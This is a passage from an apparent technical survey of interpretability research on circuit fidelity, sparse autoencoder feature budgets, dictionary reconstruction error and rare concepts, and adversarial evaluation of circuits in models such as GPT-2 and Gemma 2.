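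An earlier measure lacked this property. On one marketing question, the full model slightly preferred the wrong options (−0.04). The corrupted version gave −0.16, and a circuit of 5,000 connections gave 0.10. The earlier measure scored the circuit at 2.15, as if it had recovered 215 percent of the model's performance. The circuit's NDF is 0. It explains the model's behaviour poorly because it leans towards the right answer, which the full model did not.

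On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 (1.3 percent) of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average NDF of about 0.6. These connections link whole attention heads and MLPs and aren't separated by token, so the percentage isn't comparable with those of Kervadec and colleagues.

As with the traces, the small size depended on the search. Circuits built by scoring connections on the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections, or 52 percent, to reach the same NDF. Wu and Barez found smaller circuits by having another model write nine paraphrases of each question. They built one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, then kept whichever scored best on the original. The best of ten circuits could score well by luck, so they also tried ten random circuits for each astronomy question. The best of these scored near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000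 connections, so luck alone doesn't explain a score of 0.6.

### What the missing 40 percent means

An average NDF of 0.6 means that the circuit's preference misses the model's by an average of 40 percent of the difference that the question makes, with misses above 100 percent counted as 100 percent. It doesn't mean that the circuits work on 60 percent of questions. Random circuits score 0.1 to 0.2 because the options alone carry some information, so 0.6 is only about halfway from that baseline to a perfect score.

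The average is also a poor measure of coverage, since uniformly middling scores and a mix of high scores and zeros could produce the same average. Wu and Barez don't publish the spread across MMLU questions, but they report that all nine subjects averaged around 0.6. This rules out a mix of easy and impossible subjects, though scores could still vary greatly between questions within a subject.

They come closest to reporting a distribution in a test of gender bias in GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model. They selected 50 prompts on which the model strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun. Circuits built from the prompt alone scored above 0.8 on 27 of them, and choosing the best of ten raised this to 32, leaving 18 with no circuit above 0.8. All 50 prompts were probably easier than most, because they were selected for the model's confidence, and Wu and Barez found that faithful circuits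 are easier to find when the model is confident.

In the same test, circuits with higher fidelity were more useful for reducing bias. The researchers looked for gender-related features in the best and worst circuits for each of the 32 prompts and switched those features off. This reduced the model's bias, measured as a difference in scores, by an average of 0.81 with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst.

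The source of the missing 40 percent is unclear. It could be spread over many small contributions outside the circuit, or the search could have picked the wrong 5,000 connections. Adding more paraphrases helps less and less, so it is unlikely to close the gap by itself. In a model with eight billion parameters, 5,000 connections are only 0.3 percent of the total, and circuits of that size averaged 0.4.

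A circuit with a perfect NDF could still differ from the full model, because NDF compares only one number, the preference for the correct option. The circuit could match that preference exactly while moving probability from one wrong option to another, and NDF excludes tokens other than the options. Total variation distance would detect such changes if they were large enough.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

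Oskin's searches often found different sufficient sets for the same prediction. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such alternatives among circuits that perform a whole task. One task was to complete sentences like "After Tom and Ana had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. They trained a search to find a circuit in GPT-2 that does this with every other connection set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

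The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across the two. After 20 runs, all the circuits shared 11 connections and averaged 99.6 percent accuracy.

Chen and colleagues narrowed those 11 connections down to three that reach 86.7 percent accuracy on their own, but these three are not essential to every accurate circuit. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, although removing any two cut it to about 31 percent. When they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each group that used none of the three.

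Explanation size is still meaningful when a prediction has many sufficient sets, because the smallest one has a definite size. But finding a small circuit then doesn't identify the mechanism behind the prediction. Having many sufficient sets also helps explain why changing the search method can matter so much, since each method samples only a few of them.

A stricter fidelity test makes explanations larger and reduces the number of sets that qualify. Chen and colleagues compared searches for circuits that match the model's probabilities for all tokens with searches for circuits that only get the task right. On the name task, the two least similar circuits from the stricter search shared 34 percent of their combined connections, compared with 6 percent for the looser search. The stricter circuits were also about 1.7 times as large on average.

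### Effects of the test itself

Setting connections to zero can make explanations look larger than they need to be. A model rarely has this many zeros in normal use, so a trace may need extra connections just to keep activations within a normal range. Chen and colleagues ran the same search method on the name task with two kinds of ablation, keeping the threshold fixed. When they replaced connections with their values from another prompt, the circuits kept 1.09 percent of the connections. When they used zeros, the circuits kept 6.76 percent and were slightly less accurate.

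Both papers by Kervadec's team use zeros. In the later one, the team also tried removing attention connections at an earlier step, so that each head redistributed its attention over the rest. The results were similar. They didn't try average values, which they considered too difficult at this scale, so their traces may still be larger than necessary.

Total variation distance can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of beginning a harmful reply, and a trace reduces this to zero while keeping the other probabilities in proportion. The distance is 0.05, so the trace is within an error limit of 0.10 even though it no longer accounts for the harmful reply. An explanation that also had to preserve the chance of that reply might need many more connections.

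### Sufficient parts and the parts a model uses

Even if we knew the exact size of the smallest sufficient set, we wouldn't know how much of the model takes part in a prediction. Ablation shows what a few parts can do when the others are removed, but in normal use all of them run together. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are already active in the intact model, rather than being backups that switch on after damage. Each of the 20 circuits for the name task includes about 3 percent of GPT-2's connections, but together they include 7,382, or about 23 percent.

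They also prove that such alternatives should be common if connections contribute roughly additively to the output. A model has so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap will add up to nearly the same total. If the model's top answer leads by a large enough margin, small differences between these totals don't change the prediction. A small sufficient set may therefore exist because of this arithmetic, even when the model's computation is spread across many connections.

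One theoretical reason to expect some sparsity in the computation itself is that the known ways of fitting more operations into a layer than it has neurons work only if few of those operations are active on any one input. But "few" is relative to the total number of operations, so it could still mean thousands.

The distinction matters when someone uses an explanation to predict what the model would do on a slightly different input. If a model reaches an answer by 20 routes at once, any one of them may be a sufficient explanation. A reader who knows only one route would expect the answer to change if an edit to the text blocked that route, but the other 19 could keep the answer the same.

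## What a fixed number of features leaves unexplained

When a sparse autoencoder gives every token the same number of active features, a token that needs more of them ends up with a larger error. The autoencoder works on the activation at one place in the model, usually the residual stream after one layer. Write h for this activation, a vector that typically has a few thousand numbers. The encoder turns h into z, a much longer list with a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which in this notation is:

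**z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)**

**ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec**

**e(h) = h − ĥ**

ĥ is the rebuilt activation and e(h) is the residual. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ determines which strengths become zero. Training makes the squared length of e(h) small on average, and some versions add a penalty for active features.

Researchers often report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e(h) divided by the average squared distance between h and its mean. Both averages are over tokens, and the fraction measures the error in an activation, not in the model's prediction.

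L0 counts the active features for one token at one layer, so it doesn't measure the size of a prediction's explanation. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers. With 50 active features per token at every layer, a text of 100 tokens has 130,000 active features, and someone explaining the next token must still work out which of them matter.

### Three rules for choosing the active features

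A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of N tokens together, keeping the N × K largest strengths wherever they occur. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ and keeps any strength above it:

**JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise**

A penalty on the number of active features stops the thresholds from falling too low.

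In an invented example, a simple token has features with strengths 8, 2, 1 and 1, and a complex token has features with strengths 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. If the encoder finds these strengths exactly and the features' directions are at right angles to each other, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the strengths that the rule drops.

| Rule | Features kept, simple token | Squared error | Features kept, complex token | Squared error |
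|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 3 | 3 | 1 (1%) | 3 | 25 (19%) |
| BatchTopK, K = 3 | 1 | 6 (9%) | 5 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1.5 | 2 | 2 (3%) | 5 | 0 |

TopK leaves almost all of the error on the complex token. BatchTopK also keeps six features in total, but it moves two of them from the simple token to the complex one and cuts the total squared error from 26 to 6. JumpReLU has no fixed total and keeps seven.

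Under BatchTopK, the number of features a token keeps during training depends on the other tokens in its batch. If the complex token shared a batch with a token whose feature strengths were 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, the complex token would keep only its strongest feature and lose 64 percent of its squared length. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoftSAE* that after training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches, so the features a token keeps no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

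A threshold helps a token that has many strong features, but not one that has many weak ones. If an activation were the sum of twenty features of strength 1, a threshold of 1.5 would drop them all, while TopK would still keep three. Stępień and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that when a token has many features above the threshold, some of them may be redundant.

A low K also affects which features the dictionary learns. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether autoencoders learn the same features each time, tests this on artificial data with a known number of true features per input. The autoencoder merges or ignores some features when K is below that number, and may learn near-duplicates when K is above it.

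### Setting the number by the input

Another approach first estimates how many features an input needs, then chooses them. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, based on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas, and fitted a linear formula to predict the rating from the language model's activation on the last token. Their autoencoder uses the predicted rating to set the number of active features between 20 and 320. One passage with a predicted rating of 3.2 got 95 features, and another at 8.9 got 294.

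Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other methods and found that it had a lower reconstruction error at the same average number of active features. They also tested whether changing features could alter one fact about a city or person without altering others. AdaptiveK scored 0.62 out of 1 on this test, well above TopK with a similar number of active features.

But the training set had only 250,000 activations, one per passage, whereas a standard benchmark uses 500 million. The competing autoencoders in most of these comparisons had the same small training set, so the advantage might shrink with more data. The rating also applies to a whole passage, and even a difficult passage contains easy tokens such as commas.

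SoftSAE, a method by Stępień and colleagues, uses a small neural network to set the number of features for each activation, without outside ratings. A penalty keeps the average number near a target. On images, the network assigned low numbers to single objects on plain backgrounds and high numbers to cluttered scenes or pictures containing text.

On Gemma 2 2B, choosing the number this way did not improve the average reconstruction. These are the results for a target of 80 features:

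| Method | Average active features | Variance explained | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80.0 | 88.2% | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 88.2% | 0.116 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 87.4% | 0.093 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 86.9% | 0.015 |

Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on an input because a more specific feature already represents the same information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a feature that activates on words beginning with S but not on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" also encodes the first letter, so the autoencoder needs one active feature instead of two. The explanation is smaller and the reconstruction is just as good, but a reader who looks for the "begins with S" feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

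SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK at targets of 40 and 80, but more at a target of 20. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train a series of nested dictionaries from small to large, had much less absorption at all three targets. So a variable number of features isn't the only way to reduce absorption, or the most effective one tested. The reconstruction scores for SoftSAE and AdaptiveK are averages, so we can't tell from them whether reconstruction improved for the hardest inputs.

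### The error left over

Researchers also call a dictionary's residual its "dark matter". In 2024 it was large. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance at one layer unexplained, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power, according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025).

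Engels and colleagues asked whether the errors were random, using published dictionaries for three language models and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear formula to predict the squared length of the error from the activation, then tested it on held-out activations. The formulas accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variation between tokens, so the dictionaries fail systematically on certain kinds of activation.

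Simpler predictors did much worse in most layers. They included the token's identity, the number of active features, the norm of the activation vector and the language model's error in predicting the text. The dictionary can therefore reconstruct a token's activation well even when the language model predicts that token poorly.

Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but their errors were high on mostly the same tokens as those of smaller dictionaries. This suggests that enlarging a dictionary lowers the average error without removing the tail of large errors. Predicting most of the variation in error doesn't show how long that tail is. A formula could account for 90 percent of the variation whether the errors ranged from 20 to 22 percent of the activation or from 2 to 90 percent. Engels and colleagues plot the errors on a sample of 100 tokens but don't report the share of tokens with errors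 within a fixed limit.

They also tried to predict the error vector, including its direction. The linear formula accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variation, depending on the dictionary, and did worse for larger dictionaries and those with more active features. Engels and colleagues suggest the predictable part of the error contains features the dictionary has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when dictionaries grew but L0 did not change.

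In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the fraction of variance unexplained by a dictionary of D features:

**0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)**

It gives an error of 31 percent for 16,384 features and 22 percent for about a million, and never less than 18.6 percent, however large D is. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries tested, and nobody has proved that the remaining error is unavoidable. A higher L0 would also reduce the error.

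Poor choices by the encoder account for little of the error. When Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's features but used a slower search to select them and set their strengths, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent. Some of the error may instead arise because not everything the model represents is a sum of a few directions. For example, a quantity that the model represents along a curve may take many directions to approximate.

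Later work supports the idea that missing features cause some of the error. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size, and less of the residual was linearly predictable. Both results are what one would expect if the new dictionaries had learned features that the general ones lacked. The improvement applies to medical text, and a dictionary trained only on such text would presumably do worse on other text.

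### How much the error matters to a prediction

Engels and colleagues put the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error back into the model separately. Each part restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size, so on average a larger error reduces performance more.

For a particular prediction, a small part of an activation can matter more than the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part held only 6 or 7 percent of the variance but consisted of directions that strongly affect the model's output. When they replaced this part with another concept's version, the new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the other part.

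The survey also describes the opposite case, in which a dictionary used 593 features for a direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token of a text. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. Activation error alone can mislead in either direction, so measuring coverage as defined earlier requires running the model with the reconstruction and comparing its output on each input.

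Other methods also have residuals. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, include them as "error nodes", and Steerling-8B has a residual alongside its named concepts.

### When the dictionary has no feature for a concept

A token can also have a large error because no feature in the dictionary represents what matters about it. In that case, allowing more active features helps little.

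Training only weakly favors including rare concepts in a dictionary, because they do little to lower the average error. Suppose one feature is active on one token in a thousand and removes 1 percent of the error there, while another is active on one token in a billion and removes all of the error there. The first feature lowers the average error 10,000 times as much as the second.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of several sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that how often a concept occurred in text predicted whether a dictionary of a given size had a feature for it. They tested groups such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The model could name every London borough, but as O'Neill and colleagues note, the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, covered only about 60 percent of them. That dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods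 but none for smaller places, such as individual coffee shops.

From this, the researchers estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of about a billion features, as Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) report in *Decoding Dark Matter*. The estimate makes sense if a concept's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so that the thousandth most common concept is about a thousandth as frequent as the most common one. A dictionary that learns the most common concepts first must then double in size to reach concepts half as frequent.

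If each activation has 4,000 numbers, a dictionary of a billion features needs 8 trillion weights for a single layer, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. That is nearly 900 times as many weights as Gemma 2 9B has in total. Features that never activate would raise the number further. Examples are also scarce. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear 0.5 times on average in the 500 million tokens of a standard training run, and there is a 61 percent chance that it would not appear at all. Seeing it 1,000 times would take about a trillion tokens.

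Such gaps can exist even when explained variance is high. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained dictionaries with room for all of them. When a few features were common and most were rare, the dictionaries explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

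### Dictionaries for rare concepts

A smaller dictionary may be enough if the rare concept is concentrated in one field. Suppose the one-in-a-billion concept occurs only in a field that makes up one in 10,000 tokens. Within that field, it occurs once in 100,000 tokens. By Anthropic's rule of thumb, a dictionary of about 100,000 features could include one for the concept if trained only on text from the field. Collecting 500 million tokens of such text could still mean searching 5 trillion tokens.

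Muhamed and colleagues took this approach, starting with a general dictionary and a small sample of text from the target field. They retrieved similar passages from a large collection and trained the dictionary further on them. For physics, they used a 9,200-token sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text. The resulting dictionary had features associated with a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than a dictionary they had trained further on general text.

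They also tested whether the new features were useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off features related to gender and measured the classifier's accuracy on men and women in both professions. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0 percent with the general dictionary and 88.5 percent with the specialised one.

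Retraining the classifier after switching off the features almost eliminated this advantage, leaving 89.5 percent against 89.0 percent. Gender is also a common concept, so the test shows that training on relevant text can improve a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the method can find one-in-a-billion concepts.

Another remedy is to change what training minimises. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss over n tokens, where Lᵢ is the loss on token i, with a "tilted" loss:

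**(1/t) × ln((e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tLₙ)) / n)**

As t approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 with t = 1 and 4.9 with t = 10. On a language model with only a million parameters, training with a very large t reduced the largest errors on rare tokens while slightly raising the average error. Rare concepts still have to appear in the training data for this to help.

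Sometimes the training data matters more than the size of the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries trained on general text had no features for a chat model's refusals, but those trained on chats did. Choosing suitable text requires knowing what to look for, so we can't rely on this approach to find a rare behaviour that nobody suspects.

### Telling a large explanation from a missing one

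Allowing more active features with the same dictionary helps distinguish these problems. The error should fall quickly if the dictionary has the right features and the token just needs more of them than its budget allows. It should fall more slowly if the dictionary lacks a feature, because the autoencoder has to approximate the missing direction with others.

Suppose a dictionary has no feature for the London borough of Hounslow. It might use features for London, suburbs and place names, and leave out whatever distinguishes Hounslow from other boroughs. It could approximate the rest by using enough additional features, but the explanation would be a long list of loosely related concepts. A large explanation can therefore be a sign of a missing feature.

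| Problem | Effect of allowing more active features | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The token needs more features than the budget allows | Error falls quickly | Raise the budget for such tokens |
| The dictionary has no feature for the concept | Error falls slowly | Train on text where the concept is common, or enlarge the dictionary |
| A specific feature has absorbed a general one | Little change, because the error may already be small | Use a method that reduces absorption, such as Matryoshka |
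| The activation isn't a sum of a few directions | Error falls slowly | Use a different kind of part |

In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a technical physics passage had a budget of 298 features, but only 242 became active. The passage may have needed no more than that, or the dictionary may have contained no other relevant features. Checking the error would help distinguish between these explanations.

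A large error alone also doesn't show that the model represents the concept someone has in mind. To check, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept directly from the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes this test on a chess-playing model, where the correct board position is always known. Probes recovered the position with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for the best dictionary, so the model contained information that the dictionary had missed. But the probes too did less well on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and a larger dictionary may not help with concepts the model represents poorly.

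Adding missing features can make explanations larger. In the experiment on biographies, the general dictionary activated 602 features and the specialised one activated 908. Muhamed and colleagues found that the additional features accounted for some of what had been in the residual. A method that strictly limits explanation size might have to leave those features out again.

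## Circuits tested on the inputs they explain worst

A sparse dictionary picks new features for each token, but a circuit found for a whole task uses the same parts on every prompt. Researchers usually score such a circuit by how well it matches the model on average. They often use a margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one. Write m for the average margin over many prompts. The circuit's faithfulness is then:

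**F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)**

Here m_empty is the average margin with no parts in the circuit. An F of 1 means the circuit's average margin equals the model's, but their individual predictions can still differ. Suppose the model's margin is 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 7 on the first and −1 on the second. If m_empty is 0, F is 1 even though the circuit gets the second prompt wrong.

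*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks at the inputs that circuits explain worst rather than at average performance. Several studies from 2026 cite this test or extend the idea.

### One million pairs

The test covers three circuits that other researchers had found. Two are in GPT-2 Small, and the third is in a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs.

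The first task is indirect object identification (IOI), the name task that Chen and colleagues also used. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model should predict "Tiffany". In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any number above 94 makes sense. In the docstring task, the model reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, and should name the next parameter to describe. If the parameters include "fields, model, old" in that order and the documentation has covered "fields" and "model", the answer is "old".

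The researchers used resample ablation. They first ran the model on a corrupted input, such as a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in which no name repeats, and stored the output of every part. They then ran the model on the clean input with every connection outside the circuit set to its value from the corrupted run, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave one million pairs.

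The mean and maximum divergences were 5.15 and 14.64 for the name task, 2.09 and 5.31 for greater-than, and 3.91 and 12.07 for docstring. If the full model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is roughly −ln q, where q is the probability the circuit assigns to that token. A divergence of 5.15 then corresponds to a q of 0.6 percent, and 14.64 to less than one in two million.

### What the worst pairs have in common

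In the ten worst pairs for the name task, the object was a kiss four times and a necklace twice. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit also did especially badly on these two at the high percentiles. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic ones. However, the object in the other four of the ten worst pairs was a basketball. Judging by the names, all ten clean sentences also have a man giving something to a woman, while the corrupted sentences contain only men's names, so gender may matter too.

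On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter named "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which was not a parameter of the clean function. Some parts outside the circuit evidently carry parameter names strongly enough to override the circuit.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely number was the same as the full model's. The year in every corrupted input ends in 01, which leaves 98 higher two-digit numbers, while a year ending in 94 leaves only five. If values from the corrupted input make the circuit spread its probability more widely, the mismatch would be largest when the clean sentence allows the fewest numbers, which would explain the worst cases.

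### How much depends on the corrupted input

The mean divergences are high, and not just because of a few bad failures. On the name task, the median divergence was 5.12, almost the same as the mean. One reason for the high divergences is that the researchers mixed the inputs more freely than the original studies had. In the name task, for instance, those studies kept the object and place the same in both sentences and changed only the names.

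Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free mixing by arguing that changing the object or place outside the circuit shouldn't matter, because the published account of the name circuit doesn't involve either. But KL divergence covers every token, so a circuit can correctly prefer Tiffany to Sean and still score badly because it makes "them" more likely than either name. The researchers therefore repeated the test with pairs matched as in the original studies.

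| Task | Corrupted input | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 2.8 |
| Names | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 2.5 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 7.5 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 3.1 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 7.2 |

Matching lowers every figure, but it lowers the means much more than the maxima, so the matched results are better evidence of a tail. The errors are also clearer. In each of the ten worst matched pairs listed for the name task, the circuit confidently repeats the giver's name where the model predicts the recipient's. Eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the data. Matching keeps the object the same in both sentences, so a change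 of object can't be causing these errors.

The maxima from the freely mixed test deserve some caution. In two of the ten worst pairs for names, the correct name is listed as the circuit's most likely token, yet the divergences are above 13. Even a circuit that gave all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would diverge from a model that was certain by only about 10.8, so the listed outputs and the divergences don't seem to come from the same calculation.

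The percentiles also rank pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, so they don't measure the share of clean inputs a circuit explains. A circuit that fails on 1 percent of the million pairs might fail on 10 clean inputs whatever the corrupted input is. Or 10 corrupted inputs might disrupt it on every clean input, so that no clean input is harder than the others. The docstring failures look more like the second case. The name task shows signs of both, since five of its ten worst pairs share a corrupted sentence and four share a clean one. Estimating coverage would require one score for each clean input, such as its average over many corrupted ones.

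Sampling can miss the worst inputs, although uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a formula for how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead gives circuits that provably match the model within a set tolerance everywhere in a continuous region around chosen inputs. Others search for the most damaging ablation rather than the worst input, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider robustness to every possible ablation too strict a requirement, because small amounts of noise from many inactive parts can add up on any one input.

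### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

A circuit can reproduce almost all of a model's correct answers and still fail to reproduce most of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 100,000 prompts from the name task, and the model scored the wrong name higher on 884 of them. They then tested the published circuit, replacing the other attention heads' outputs with averages. Its faithfulness was 0.956, and it matched the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Because the model made so few mistakes, the circuit still matched it on about 98.8 percent of all prompts.

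Only two names are possible answers, so when the circuit does not reproduce one of GPT-2's mistakes, it gives the correct answer. It is a better account of how to do the task than of what GPT-2 does. Three circuits from automatic searches reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 percent of the mistakes, even though the searches were designed to match the model's full output rather than the correct answer.

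Mistakes tend to be close calls that a small disturbance could reverse, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. The gap remained for every circuit they tested on the name task but shrank in several tests on science exam questions. Giving mistakes half the total weight during one search raised agreement on them from 9.3 to 37.0 percent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

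Adding selected attention heads to the published circuit worked better. The researchers searched for heads to add at particular positions in the sentence and chose 63 pairs of a head and a position. On new prompts, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on mistakes to 41.3 percent at most. Adding parts that the original circuit lacked was therefore enough to explain these mistakes, without using the whole model.

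In the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases. So information about the object affects the choice of name through a route outside the published circuit, as the 2024 results had hinted. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters, so it neither confirms nor rules out the earlier suggestion that romantic objects have a special role.

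Not every circuit fails this way. On the docstring task, one automatically found circuit with 500 connections matched 69.4 percent of the model's mistakes and 65.6 percent of its correct answers, so it was mediocre on both.

### When a bad score is an artefact

Some extreme scores on single inputs come from the formula rather than the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study a common measure that divides the circuit's response by the model's. The response is the change in output between the corrupted and the clean input, and unfaithfulness is how far the ratio is from 1. If the model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.72, the unfaithfulness is 0.10. If the model's response is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, the circuit is still off by 0.08, but the unfaithfulness is 4.

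Wu and colleagues conclude that large differences between inputs on this measure are mostly benign. Their argument applies to any score that divides by the model's response on one input. It doesn't explain the 2024 results, because KL divergence involves no such division. It also doesn't explain the missing mistakes, which the researchers counted directly.

Average scores can also mislead someone choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same search method found from different random starts. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out prompts. In one group of these misranked pairs, choosing the circuit with the better score lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

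### Whether one circuit can serve a whole task

A model may not handle all the inputs in a human-defined task the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks, including the name task, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They wrote 32 variants that kept the task but changed the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit with 5 percent of the model's connections, then tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the second variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

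The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit for the box task scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. An input on which a shared circuit fails may therefore have an equally small circuit of its own, so the failure is not evidence that the input needs a large explanation.

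Averaging over a mixed data set can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition and box prompts, the one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found separately scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Most of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so a reader who saw only its high scores could mistake two mechanisms for one.

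Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts from the name task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by the sentence's wording instead. Franco and colleagues found that the same attention head copies the name in both GPT-2 groups but receives different information in each. When the recipient comes second, other heads mark that name as the second item in a pair, a cue that can't work when the recipient comes first.

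### Different circuits that do the same thing

Circuits with different connections may still do the same job, like the 20 that Chen and colleagues found for the name task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared circuits for common and rare words on the same task. In their main task, copying, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should predict D. They divided words into four bands by frequency and added a fifth set that followed natural frequencies. They ran three searches for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave them 75 circuits.

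In the largest model, circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2 percent of the connections, compared with 2.5 percent for the most common band. Circuits for different bands shared an average of 36.6 percent of their combined connections, but circuits from two searches on the same band shared only 38.5 percent, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the circuits are specialised.

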